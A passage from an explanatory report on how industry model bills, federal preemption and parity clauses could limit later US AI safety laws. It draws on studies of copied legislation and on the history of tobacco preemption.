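# Industry model bills, preemption and the room left for AI safety laws in the United States

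## How a law passed today can limit the laws passed later

Congress and the state legislatures can both pass laws about artificial intelligence, and so far the states have passed most of them. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws that states had passed that year by July 1. A few state laws, including ones that California and New York passed in 2025, are frontier AI laws, which apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These statutes usually define their coverage by training compute (the computing power used to train the model) and the developer's revenue.

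Other bills instead limit what governments may do about AI. Industry groups draft some of them for state legislators. Others come from members of Congress who want one national rule to replace many state ones. Which of their clauses, enacted or proposed, would stop a later legislature from regulating frontier AI, and how firmly?

How much a clause limits later laws depends on what it forbids and what kind of law contains it. If a clause in an ordinary state statute rules out nearly all AI regulation, it lasts only until that state's legislature repeals it. A much narrower clause in a federal statute binds all fifty state legislatures, and none of them can repeal it.

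### Model bills and who writes them

A model bill is a draft law that a company, association or advocacy group writes for legislators in several states to introduce. Groups with very different aims use them. To study how AI bills borrow wording, the ACLU (2026) compared the bills with a template from Workday, which sells human-resources software, and with the Online Civil Rights Act, a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

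The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a nonprofit that specialises in model bills and promotes limited government, free markets and federalism. Its guide for legislators, *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), puts its membership at more than 2,000 state legislators, nearly a third of the national total. Businesses, foundations and trade associations can also join or give money. ALEC's *Private Enterprise Advisory Council* lists business advisers for 2026 from the US Chamber of Commerce, the tobacco company Altria and the internet trade association NetChoice, among others.

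To become an ALEC model, a draft first needs a member legislator to sponsor it. One of eleven task forces then hears from experts and votes on the draft. The task force's private members and legislators vote separately, and both groups must approve it. A board made up only of elected officials makes the final decision. According to ALEC's *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026), ALEC publishes every model it adopts, and each one expires after ten years unless the members renew it.

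InfluenceWatch, a website friendly to ALEC, and *What is ALEC?*, from its critics at ALEC Exposed, both describe the separate votes but disagree about what they mean. ALEC stresses that legislators have the final say, while the critics stress that corporations sit as equals with lawmakers on the task forces. Both points are correct, because companies cannot adopt a model bill by themselves, but a draft does not reach the board if the private members vote it down.

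A legislator can also sponsor a bill that someone else wrote. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, reported in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it had drafted the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act, which ALEC's public and private members voted to adopt at their July 2025 meeting in Indianapolis. The practice of letting interested firms speak for a draft predates AI policy. Minutes from ALEC (2010) record a representative of the travel company Expedia speaking about a proposed model bill, which both sectors then passed without opposition.

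ALEC approved 44 model policies at its Indianapolis meeting, including two more AI templates, the Right to Compute Act and the Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act. None of them has legal force until a legislature passes it. Statutes can also influence templates. Montana had already enacted a right-to-compute law, which Morabito credits with helping to inspire ALEC's version.

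### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one. Congress can preempt the states because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". States can generally preempt their cities and counties. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where the text of a statute or regulation explicitly displaces other laws, from implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement from the law's structure and purpose.

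Suppose Congress requires every developer of a large AI model to publish a safety plan each year, and one state already requires a plan and an outside audit.

- **Express preemption.** The federal act forbids states to impose requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. The audit rule falls.
- **Field preemption.** The act has no such sentence, but it creates an agency that licenses and inspects models in great detail. A court might conclude that Congress left no room for state rules, as courts have concluded for nuclear safety and locomotive equipment.
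- **Conflict preemption.** The act orders developers to keep audit results secret while the state orders them to publish. Nobody can obey both. A state rule can also fall if obedience to both is possible but the rule obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve, such as a single light rule for the whole country.

Congress can make its safety-plan rule a floor, which lets states demand more and keeps the audit rule in force, or a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more. It can also add a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the preemption clause leaves in force. A clause that saves "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that cover conduct whatever technology is used, would still let a customer sue the developer for fraud, but it would probably not save the audit rule, which applies only to AI. The effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its specific words, according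 to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022).

Even careful wording does not fully settle which state laws a federal statute preempts. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules impliedly preempted certain injury lawsuits, although the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. Courts sometimes presume instead that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. But the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express preemption clauses. Any exact prediction of how courts would apply a loosely worded AI clause is therefore partly a guess.

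The arguments over preemption are much older than AI. Supporters point out that without it, a firm selling nationwide can face fifty overlapping or contradictory sets of rules, and that a federal agency can gather expertise that city councils and juries lack. Opponents want states to be free to try different policies, and they value state lawsuits as a way to catch harms that regulators failed to foresee. The opponents' argument is strongest when federal law bars stricter state rules but imposes few of its own, because the activity then goes largely unregulated.

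### How long each kind of limit lasts

An ordinary state statute is the weakest way to restrain a later legislature, since that legislature can repeal it. In *State Con Law Case of the Week*, Sanders (2021) finds this rule in the work of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that acts of Parliament limiting later parliaments are not binding. Blackstone quoted Cicero's reason, which was that whoever repeals a law also repeals the clause that guards against its repeal. The California Supreme Court stated the same rule in a 1952 case, which Micheli (2023) discusses in *Binding a Future Legislature*. Posner and Vermeule (2002) challenge the rule in *Legislative Entrenchment* but accept that the US Supreme Court sees it as a constitutional axiom.

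Sanders calls the rule "mostly correct", and contracts are the main exception. Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause* describes *Fletcher v. Peck*, an 1810 case that arose after a legislature annulled a land grant made by its predecessor. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that general legislation cannot bind successors but held that a law that is in its nature a contract can. *Temporal Limits on Lawmaking Powers* recounts that a later chief justice, Roger Taney, wanted tighter limits on legislatures' power to bind their successors by contract. For AI, this means that a state may have to honour a contract giving a data-centre company a tax exemption, but it can repeal an ordinary statute that favours light regulation.

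Until the legislature repeals a right-to-compute law, the law binds everyone in the state who lacks the power to repeal it, above all cities and state agencies. They can't exempt their own rules from it, as the legislature can by writing an exception into its next AI bill. Repeal also takes a majority in both chambers and usually the governor's signature, so a party that controls one chamber can block it for years.

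A state constitutional amendment binds the legislature itself. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR 6* (2025) would have created a constitutional right to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" and barred "discriminatory" restrictions that unreasonably burden it. The state House killed the proposal by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6*. Had it passed, repealing it would have required another amendment. In New Hampshire, that takes 60% of the legislature (at least 240 representatives and 15 senators) and then two-thirds of the votes cast at the polls, according to Ballotpedia's *New Hampshire Eliminate Office of Register of Probate Amendment (2026)*. Ten of the 24 senators could therefore have blocked a repeal.

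A federal statute outranks state constitutions as well as state statutes. A later Congress can repeal it, just as a later Montana legislature can repeal Montana's law, but a state under a federal ceiling can only ask Congress to do so. Congress can also set an end date. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would displace state laws on AI development for only three years. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard might come.

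Presidential statements of policy do not preempt state laws by themselves. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that it considers unduly burdensome. The law firm Morgan Lewis' client note *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advised companies that existing state laws stay in effect unless Congress acts.

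The privacy group EPIC also argues that federal agencies cannot displace state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This claim is less clear-cut, because a valid federal regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can. EPIC's argument therefore depends on whether Congress has already given some agency enough power over AI to issue such a regulation.

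### Non-discrimination clauses

Many of the AI texts contain a non-discrimination clause and do not mention preemption. Such a clause bars government from treating a technology or industry worse than comparable ones. These clauses vary in what they restrict.

A tax parity law restricts only taxes. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* would prohibit, for example, a tax on AI products that does not also fall on "equivalent" software. A state could still tax AI companies under the rules that apply to everyone else.

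Regulatory parity extends the idea to all regulation. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, recommends an Idaho bill on the principle that AI should face no "special or discriminatory regulation". A frontier AI law is special regulation by design, so a clause like this threatens it far more directly than tax parity does. ALEC also uses parity in other fields. A model bill it approved in 2026 would forbid local governments to regulate co-owned homes differently from other homes.

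A law can also impose a heightened burden of justification on later government actions. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government actions that restrict the lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The requirement applies even to a rule that limits every kind of computing equally. Its wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test to meet in US constitutional law, which courts apply to many restrictions on speech. ALEC's Golden Girls Act of 2026, a model bill about how many unrelated people may share a house, uses the same formula but requires only a legitimate health or safety reason.

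This is all separate from anti-discrimination law, the civil-rights law that protects people from unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex or disability. The names are easy to confuse, and ALEC adopted a template of each kind at the same meeting. ALEC's *Technology‑Neutral Anti‑Discrimination Clarification Act* provides that discrimination against a person remains illegal when someone carries it out with an algorithm. Its developer safe harbour frees the technology's maker from liability unless the maker intended, directed or knowingly assisted the discrimination.

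Morabito argues for neutral rules because laws against fraud and discrimination already cover AI, so legislators should punish harmful conduct rather than regulate the tool. On this view, extra paperwork for AI falls hardest on small firms trying to compete with large ones. The argument works well for harms that existing law already describes, but less well for frontier AI laws. Those laws often aim to make developers look for dangers before anyone is hurt, whereas fraud and negligence suits usually begin after the damage.

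Parity clauses are also hard to apply, because a court cannot decide whether AI has been treated worse without first choosing a product, firm or activity to compare it with. That choice has already been disputed under the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bans "discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". When Maryland taxed digital advertising, opponents called the tax discriminatory because print and broadcast ads were untaxed. According to an analysis published by the California State Senate, this is the wrong comparison, since the tax really reaches untaxed consumption and uses ad revenue as a proxy for it. The choice is even harder for frontier AI. A requirement that developers file safety reports on a model seems to single it out compared with a spreadsheet program, but seems light compared with the regulation of new drugs or airliners. ALEC's tax template refers to "comparable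 technology sectors" without listing any, though one of its provisions requires no comparison, because it prohibits any tax specifically on the computing power that AI systems use, whatever other industries pay.

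## How template bills spread between states: what the studies measured

How much a model bill matters depends on how often legislators use it and how closely they follow it. Political scientists treat the copying of model bills as a case of policy diffusion, the spread of laws from one government to another. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, names learning as one cause, in which legislators copy a policy because it worked elsewhere or because they expect it to help them win re-election. Another cause, imitation, can spread a policy whether or not it succeeded. A template makes both easier because someone else has already drafted the bill.

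Sponsors rarely say in a bill where its wording came from, so researchers compare bills and measure how much wording the bills share. They call this shared wording text reuse.

### How researchers detect copied text

Suppose a template contains the sentence "The developer shall publish a safety plan", and a state bill contains "The developer shall publish a written safety plan". A person would see the copying at once, but checking thousands of bills by computer requires a score for how similar two texts are.

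Cosine similarity compares word counts. The researcher drops common words such as "the" and "a", turns each text into a list of counts (A for the template, B for the bill), and calculates

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²).

The template sentence has five words left, and the bill has the same five plus "written". The score is 5 / (√5 × √6), or 0.91, where 1 means the same mix of words and 0 means no words in common. The score doesn't depend on word order, so "A state may override a city" and "A city may override a state" get a 1 even though they mean opposite things.

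Alignment does take account of word order. The usual method, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, comes from molecular biology, where researchers use it to match genetic sequences. It finds the best-matching stretch of two texts by adding points for each matching word and subtracting points for each mismatch or gap. If a match adds 2 points and a mismatch or gap subtracts 1, the safety-plan sentences score 13, because they have seven matching words and one gap, for "written". The two sentences about states and cities score 7, while an exact copy would score 12.

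Fuzzy matching compares characters. Adding "written" and a space takes eight insertions, and the two sentences have 90 characters in total, so they are 1 − 8/90, or 91%, similar. A "partial" version compares the shorter text with the best-matching stretch of the longer one, which helps find a template sentence inside a long paragraph of a bill.

Legal boilerplate can cause false matches with any of these methods. For example, two bills on unrelated subjects may both open with "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly". *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018), the source of this example, compares each matching passage with 1,000 randomly chosen ones and reduces its score in proportion to their average cosine similarity. A passage with an average similarity of 0.4 loses 40% of its score.

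Linder and colleagues applied alignment to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, comparing each bill with the 500 that looked most like it. Of the roughly 225 million pairs, only 1.3 million scored above 100 and 43,000 above 1,000. To see what a score means, they checked a sample of pairs against lists of bills on the same policy from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Pairs with scores well above 100 were very likely to be on the same list, so a high score is good evidence that two bills propose similar policies. But most pairs on the same list scored lower than that, so a low score is poor evidence that the policies differ. Alignment did slightly better than cosine similarity at this task.

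### Why some legislatures copy more than others

States enacted 231 laws based on ALEC model bills in 1995, according to a leaked internal ALEC scorecard. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) combined the scorecard with a survey of state legislators from the same year. Virginia enacted the most, with 21, and the median state enacted three. Montana, which passed a right-to-compute law three decades later, enacted 10.

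His explanation is legislative capacity. Writing a bill takes ideas, research, legal drafting and expert witnesses, and ALEC supplies all of these cheaply. Legislators with little time and few staff should rely on it most, especially if they already favour business. The data from 49 states fit this account. His model predicted 14 ALEC enactments where legislators spent the least time on policy, as opposed to campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two where they spent the most. The effect of weak capacity was large in conservative states, but in the most liberal ones it was too small to distinguish from zero.

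Hertel-Fernandez traced sponsorship in ten states and found that 53% of legislators had put their names to at least one ALEC bill. Members with no committee leadership posts, who had less access to expert staff, took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for members with three or more posts. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative whose staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week, called ALEC "a great resource".

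The scorecard covers a single year. ALEC had some reason to exaggerate its success, but it compiled the list for internal use, and when Hertel-Fernandez checked ten states, he found nearly all of the laws it claimed there. A bigger limitation is the lack of similar data for groups on the left, so the study cannot show whether understaffed legislatures favour business templates in particular or would take any well-made template from a group they trust.

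*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) compared the text of nearly 400 laws that states passed on 12 policies between 1982 and 2014. It scored each law from 0 to 100 by its cosine similarity to the closest earlier law from another state. It then compared the scores with how "professional" each legislature was, which in this literature means long sessions, well-funded staff and higher salaries. It estimated that a law from California, the most professional legislature, would score 14 to 21 points lower than one from New Hampshire, the least professional. Where an interest group had circulated a model bill, scores were about nine points higher.

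The researchers suspected that money for staff explained most of the difference between legislatures. The result for staff spending was significant in their main analysis but not in a second one with weaker statistical assumptions, so the evidence is stronger for capacity in general than for staff in particular.

Two of their examples show how to read the scale. Indiana's 2000 law on the safe surrender of newborns scored 71.2 against Texas's 1999 law. Indiana's legislators had changed the age limit and protected the identity of the person who leaves the child. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 88.0 against Florida's, even though Oklahoma's legislators had made a major change, extending it to people who use deadly force at work. A clause on AI could change just as much with little effect on the score. For example, if a state took a template that forbids discriminatory taxes and changed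 "taxes" to "taxes or regulations", the clause would threaten frontier AI laws.

Copying can also carry mistakes into a bill. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model.

Complex policies are a partial exception to the capacity explanation. *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020) studied 18 policies and found that legislatures rework complex policies more than simple ones. Legislatures with few resources rewrote the complex ones about as much as well-resourced legislatures did. If AI bills follow this pattern, states will adapt long templates on algorithmic discrimination to local needs and pass short ones on tax parity or the right to compute nearly as drafted. This is a guess, because the study did not cover AI laws.

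### How much lawmaking comes from templates

In 2019, *USA Today* and the *Arizona Republic* produced the best-known count of copied bills by comparing state bills with known model bills, using the equivalent of 150 computers running for months. According to their announcement on Business Wire, they found about 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copied from models. More than 2,100 of these, or about one in five, became law.

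The ten thousand near-complete copies of model bills were around 2% of the bills that legislatures considered. This comparison is rough because the total, half a million bills, comes from the database that Linder and colleagues used, which has gaps and covers an earlier, overlapping period of eight years.

Garrett and Jansa, who had studied borrowing from interest groups, nevertheless considered the practice serious. In LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, they reported that many of the state laws they examined were based on language from unelected groups. They questioned whether such states still serve as laboratories for new policy or merely carry out national agendas.

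Kroeger, Karch and Callaghan (2022), in *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism*, objected that nobody can judge the influence of model bills without comparing them with other sources. They analysed more than 2,400 state bills that challenged 12 national policies, and more than 1,000 model bills. Legislators were more likely to write a bill internally, or to take text from another state, than to use a model bill. They concluded that cases in which special interests exploit state legislatures for partisan ends were "far from the norm".

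This is the best evidence against the view that lobbyists write most state law, because it compares model bills with the alternatives. It doesn't rule out indirect influence, since a legislator who copies a neighbouring state's law may be copying text that itself came from a template. Hansen and colleagues raise this possibility about their own data. The sample also consists of bills that resist federal policy, so the findings may not hold for bills on other subjects.

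*Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies* (LaCombe, Audero and Spicka, 2025) traced the spread of state bans on gender-affirming care and on conversion therapy. In both cases, legislators had borrowed extensively from interest groups and from other states, but the groups were more central to the spread of the bans on gender-affirming care. States mostly borrowed from others with similar politics.

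Linder and colleagues also found a difference between the parties. Among pairs of bills sponsored by Republicans in different states, 0.66% scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. They attribute the gap to a Republican Party united by a broad ideology and a Democratic Party made up of groups with more local aims. A template for light AI regulation might therefore spread easily among Republican legislators, although the party's disagreements over AI could weaken the effect.

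Legislators also have good reasons to borrow bills. Borrowing saves part-time legislators work that colleagues elsewhere have already done, and people and firms that operate in several states benefit when the rules are alike. Model laws are a normal tool of government outside ALEC too. The Uniform Law Commission offers hundreds of them, and the national association of state insurance regulators offers more than 200. According to the Center for Public Integrity, reporters on the 2019 investigation interviewed 44 legislators who had sponsored or signed on to model bills, and most of those who spoke were open about where they got the idea.

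Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* reports a study by Dorrell and Jansa, which found that copied state laws were about 12% less successful than customised ones. The study covered laws on bullying, youth vaping and organ donation, and measured results with health surveys and donor registrations. Jansa suggested that negotiating a bill brings in people who spot problems and later help make the law work. But he also said, "Adopting a copied policy is better than not adopting any policy."

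That finding supports borrowing when a state has a problem and no law to address it. It is little help in judging clauses that restrain government. A non-discrimination clause does good or harm mostly by keeping cities and agencies from adopting AI laws, and no survey counts laws that were never adopted.

### From model bill to test case

A template that leads to a lawsuit can have effects beyond the states that pass it. In *Courts-First Federalism*, Yingling and Mallinson (2024) argue that interest groups and sympathetic states increasingly use federal courts, rather than Congress, to change national policy. A group drafts a model law that tests the limits of federal law, a state enacts it, someone sues, and a federal court rules. If the case reaches the Supreme Court, the ruling on one state's statute can change the law for all fifty. The state risks little, because a defeat usually leaves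 the balance of federal and state power unchanged.

Yingling and Mallinson identified 45 state laws from 2005 to 2012 that derived from ALEC models. They linked 11 of these laws to federal litigation and two of the 11 (18%) to Supreme Court decisions. They compared that share with the roughly 1% of petitions that the Court agrees to hear.

The comparison overstates how reliable the route is. Two decisions out of 45 laws is about 4%, and most of the litigated laws were versions of one health-care template. Those led to a single Supreme Court case, *NFIB v. Sebelius*, in which states challenged the federal Affordable Care Act itself. The case might well have reached the Court without any ALEC law. The other decision, *Arizona v. United States*, is a better example of a state law testing federal limits, and Arizona lost on three of the four disputed provisions.

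It is also unclear how often anyone writes a model law to provoke a lawsuit. Yingling and Mallinson think it happens, and they note that ALEC has begun to file briefs in other parties' cases, but they leave the drafters' intentions to further research. A group that loses in court can use the ruling to guide its next draft. After a court partly invalidated a Texas voter-identification law that began as an ALEC model, ALEC worked with Texas legislators on a revised version.

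For AI, this route would matter most if Congress enacted a ceiling on state AI rules. A state could then pass a law just beyond the apparent limit and force the courts to decide where the limit lies. Shared wording could also matter in state courts, because judges sometimes borrow from other states' rulings even though they don't have to follow them. The first decision on what "narrowly tailored" means in a right-to-compute law could influence courts in every state that has copied the phrase.

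### Templates in AI bills

Few AI bills closely follow a template. For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, part of the ACLU's project with Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 1,564 came from the states and 240 from Congress.

The researchers used partial fuzzy matching to look in bills for text from three templates: Workday's, the Lawyers' Committee's, and ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. They ignored sentences of fewer than ten words. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences were each at least 80% similar to text in the bill.

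| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The 25 matches are 1.4% of the sample. That share is low partly because many of the bills deal with other subjects, such as deepfakes or creating task forces. The Workday and Lawyers' Committee templates are closest in subject to the 319 bills on consumer protection and system regulation. Even if all 21 of their matches came from that group, they would make up less than 7% of it.

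Five of the bills that matched the Lawyers' Committee template were in Congress, while all those that matched Workday's or ALEC's were in state legislatures. The ALEC matches were in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, none of which had bills that matched the other two templates. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence, except that it leaves out the part on data security. The ACLU endorsed that bill, so it has a stake in the subject, but its researchers applied the same threshold to all three templates.

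Bills matching the Workday template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The news site The Record had published the template in March 2024, and Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and organised opposition after that may have contributed to the fall. That is plausible, though a drop of four bills could also be chance.

The dates also show why shared wording does not prove who copied whom. Four of the bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee template date from 2023, but the committee released the template only in December of that year. ALEC finalised its template in August 2024, when most state legislatures had finished their sessions, yet two of its four matching bills are from 2024. Legislators may have seen early drafts, but it is just as possible that the templates' drafters borrowed from existing bills, or that both used an older text. Pham and colleagues acknowledge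 the same uncertainty about Workday, since they don't know whether or when legislators received its draft.

The count has two more serious gaps for clauses that could restrict frontier AI laws. ALEC adopted its AI tax, right-to-compute and technology-neutral templates in July 2025, three months after the data end, so the study does not cover their spread. The ten-sentence threshold suits long bills but could miss a one-sentence ban on "discriminatory" AI regulation, even if a state copied it word for word.

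Influence can also leave no shared wording. According to Hertel-Fernandez, Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings and "disguise them a little bit". If a bill is reworded thoroughly enough, no method of comparing texts can detect the influence. Nor can these methods detect a successful campaign to stop a bill, because there is no new law to compare.

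Linder and colleagues point out that agencies and courts in different states can apply identical text differently. This is especially likely for non-discrimination clauses, because courts in two states could compare AI with different products and so reach opposite results on the same sentence.

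## Tobacco: weak state laws that barred stronger local ones

Comparing texts can show where a clause came from, but its effect on later laws can take decades to see, and tobacco laws have a record that long. Congress has limited state rules on cigarette labels and advertising since 1965, and from the 1980s the cigarette industry lobbied states to stop cities from passing stricter smoking ordinances.

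### The federal cigarette acts of 1965 and 1969

In 1964, an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesperson on public health, reported that smoking was hazardous enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then issued a rule that would have made cigarette companies warn of death from cancer on every pack and in every advertisement. New York and other states also moved to regulate.

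Congress asked the FTC to hold back its rule and in July 1965 passed a milder law, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992). The law required packs to carry a caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It barred any government body, state or federal, from requiring any other "statement relating to smoking and health" on packs, or any at all in advertisements.

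The part of this limit that covered advertising was due to expire on July 1, 1969. As the date approached, the FTC revived its rule, the Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television, and the California Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print as well as on the air. Congress responded with a second act that strengthened the label, banned broadcast advertising and replaced the expiring clause with a broader one. The new clause barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. It no longer restrained federal agencies, and the FTC extended the warnings to print advertisements in 1972.

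In 1969, the approaching end date of a federal limit on state tobacco laws gave Congress a reason to act, and Congress replaced the limit with a wider one that had no end date. An end date, like the three years in the June 2026 draft on AI, therefore doesn't guarantee that states will get their powers back.

### What survived in the courts

A preemption clause can block lawsuits as well as statutes, because the threat of damages also makes companies change what they do. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one of them, Liggett, had broken promises in its advertising. The companies argued that the federal acts protected them from liability for anything they did after 1965. They had been fighting smoking lawsuits since the 1950s, but this was apparently the first time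 they had used the clause against a damages claim.

The Supreme Court held that the 1965 clause blocked no damages claims, since it covered only rules that require a particular "statement". The justices split over the 1969 wording. Three would have let all the claims proceed, and two would have blocked them all. The other four, whose view decided the outcome, read "requirement or prohibition" to include duties under the common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence and fraud. They then asked which duty each claim relied on.

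This test blocked a claim that the companies should have put more warnings in their advertisements after 1969, and a claim that the advertisements had played down the federal warning. Claims for broken promises, deliberate lies and conspiracy to defraud survived because the duties behind them are not specific to smoking. Congress can settle the matter more simply, as it did in 1986 when it required warnings on smokeless tobacco, preempted other required statements and expressly preserved damages suits.

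*Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001) concerned Massachusetts regulations that banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. The state argued that it was regulating the location of advertisements, not their content, and that it aimed to protect children. Five justices held that federal law preempted the cigarette rules, because concern about children seeing the advertisements could not be separated from concern about smoking and health. States could still apply general zoning rules to cigarette advertisements "on equal terms with other products". The federal clause thus worked much like a non-discrimination clause, since Massachusetts could ban all billboards near schools but could not single out those for cigarettes.

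In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine alleged that manufacturers had sold "light" cigarettes as lower in tar while knowing that people compensate by taking bigger puffs or covering the filter's air holes. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed by five votes to four because Maine's unfair trade practices law creates a general duty not to deceive and doesn't mention smoking or health, unlike the Massachusetts rules, which had targeted tobacco.

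If courts read a federal AI ceiling the same way, fraud suits against developers would probably survive, but suits arguing that a developer should have disclosed more might not. That would leave a gap, because a developer that says little about its model's dangers makes few statements that a fraud suit could challenge.

### What Congress gave back in 2009

Congress loosened the advertising clause after about 39 years. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which put tobacco products under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lets states and cities restrict the "time, place, and manner, but not content" of cigarette advertising, in the words of the FDA's *Section 203 of the Tobacco Control Act*. Federal law no longer preempted rules like the Massachusetts one, but they still faced a First Amendment problem. The Court had struck down the state's matching rules for cigars and smokeless tobacco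 under that amendment's protection of free speech.

The 2009 act also divided authority over tobacco products between the federal government and the states. Under *Section 916 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, states cannot add to federal requirements on product standards, premarket review, labelling or manufacturing. They can go further than federal law on sale, distribution and use, and on "information reporting to the State". The act does not affect state product-liability law.

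Tobacco companies have argued that a ban on flavoured products is a product standard, which only the federal government can set. By November 2022 every court to consider the argument had rejected it, according to the O'Neill Institute (2022), a health-law centre at Georgetown University. If authority over AI were divided in a similar way, only the federal government could set standards for models, but a state could still require developers to report safety incidents to it.

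### Ceilings on city smoking rules

City councils were harder for the tobacco industry to influence than state legislatures. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that the industry and its allies would often introduce a state bill to preempt local smoke-free ordinances soon after a state's first cities adopted or considered them. Many of the resulting laws combined a weak statewide restriction, full of exemptions, with a ban on stricter local rules.

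In public, usually through other organisations, the companies called for a "level playing field" among businesses in different towns, freedom for owners to set their own smoking policies, and protection for restaurants and bars from lost trade. Their internal documents show they worried that strong smoke-free laws would make smoking less socially acceptable and reduce cigarette sales. That worry explains why the industry wanted uniform rules to be weak, though it doesn't make the public arguments wrong.

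*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) dates the first state law barring stronger local tobacco rules to 1985, though Mowery and colleagues' figures put a Michigan law that covered only restaurants about two years earlier. The number of such laws rose sharply in the 1990s. *Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel, Carol and Jordan, 1997), which reviewed bills introduced in 1996, still called preemption "an emerging public health problem". According to Mowery and colleagues, tobacco-control advocates took several years to agree that preemption was dangerous, and more states adopted it in the meantime. *Preemption in Tobacco Control: A Framework for Other Areas of Public Health* says that companies also had preemption clauses inserted into other legislation, where opponents could more easily miss them.

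The industry also sued cities, claiming that state law already preempted their ordinances. For *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*, Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz collected lawsuits, both filed and threatened, and read once-secret company documents. They found that the industry usually lost in court. Even a suit the industry loses can discourage a small city that would have to pay for its defence, and Chakraborty and colleagues cite research in which local officials often abandoned or delayed policies when faced with preemption.

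A state clause can discourage local laws even if it doesn't preempt them. For years, many people believed that South Carolina law barred local smoking rules. In 2008 the state's supreme court ruled that it did not, and many localities then passed smoke-free laws.

### Illinois, from about 1990 to 2005

In about 1990, Illinois barred localities from restricting smoking more strictly than the state did in government workplaces, private workplaces and restaurants, although some communities that already had restrictions could strengthen them. Other localities still could not pass stronger restrictions for any of the three settings at the end of 2004, according to *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government Work Sites*, a review by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

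Illinois repealed its ceiling on local smoking laws in 2005. Six other states removed at least part of their ceilings between 2005 and 2009, all while passing a statewide smoking law. Illinois passed its repeal as a separate measure, so it best shows what localities do when they regain their powers. Chakraborty and colleagues found two local smoke-free workplace laws there between 1999 and the repeal, and 27 between 2006 and 2015. Starting in the year of the repeal, 30 localities passed smoke-free laws for restaurants or bars.

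Some of those laws would probably have come later anyway, because smoke-free rules were spreading across the country. Another CDC analysis found that comprehensive smoke-free laws covered one of the 50 largest US cities in 2000 and 30 in 2012. But it is unlikely that so many Illinois localities could have passed such laws while the state still barred local rules stronger than its own.

### How often and how fast states repealed their ceilings

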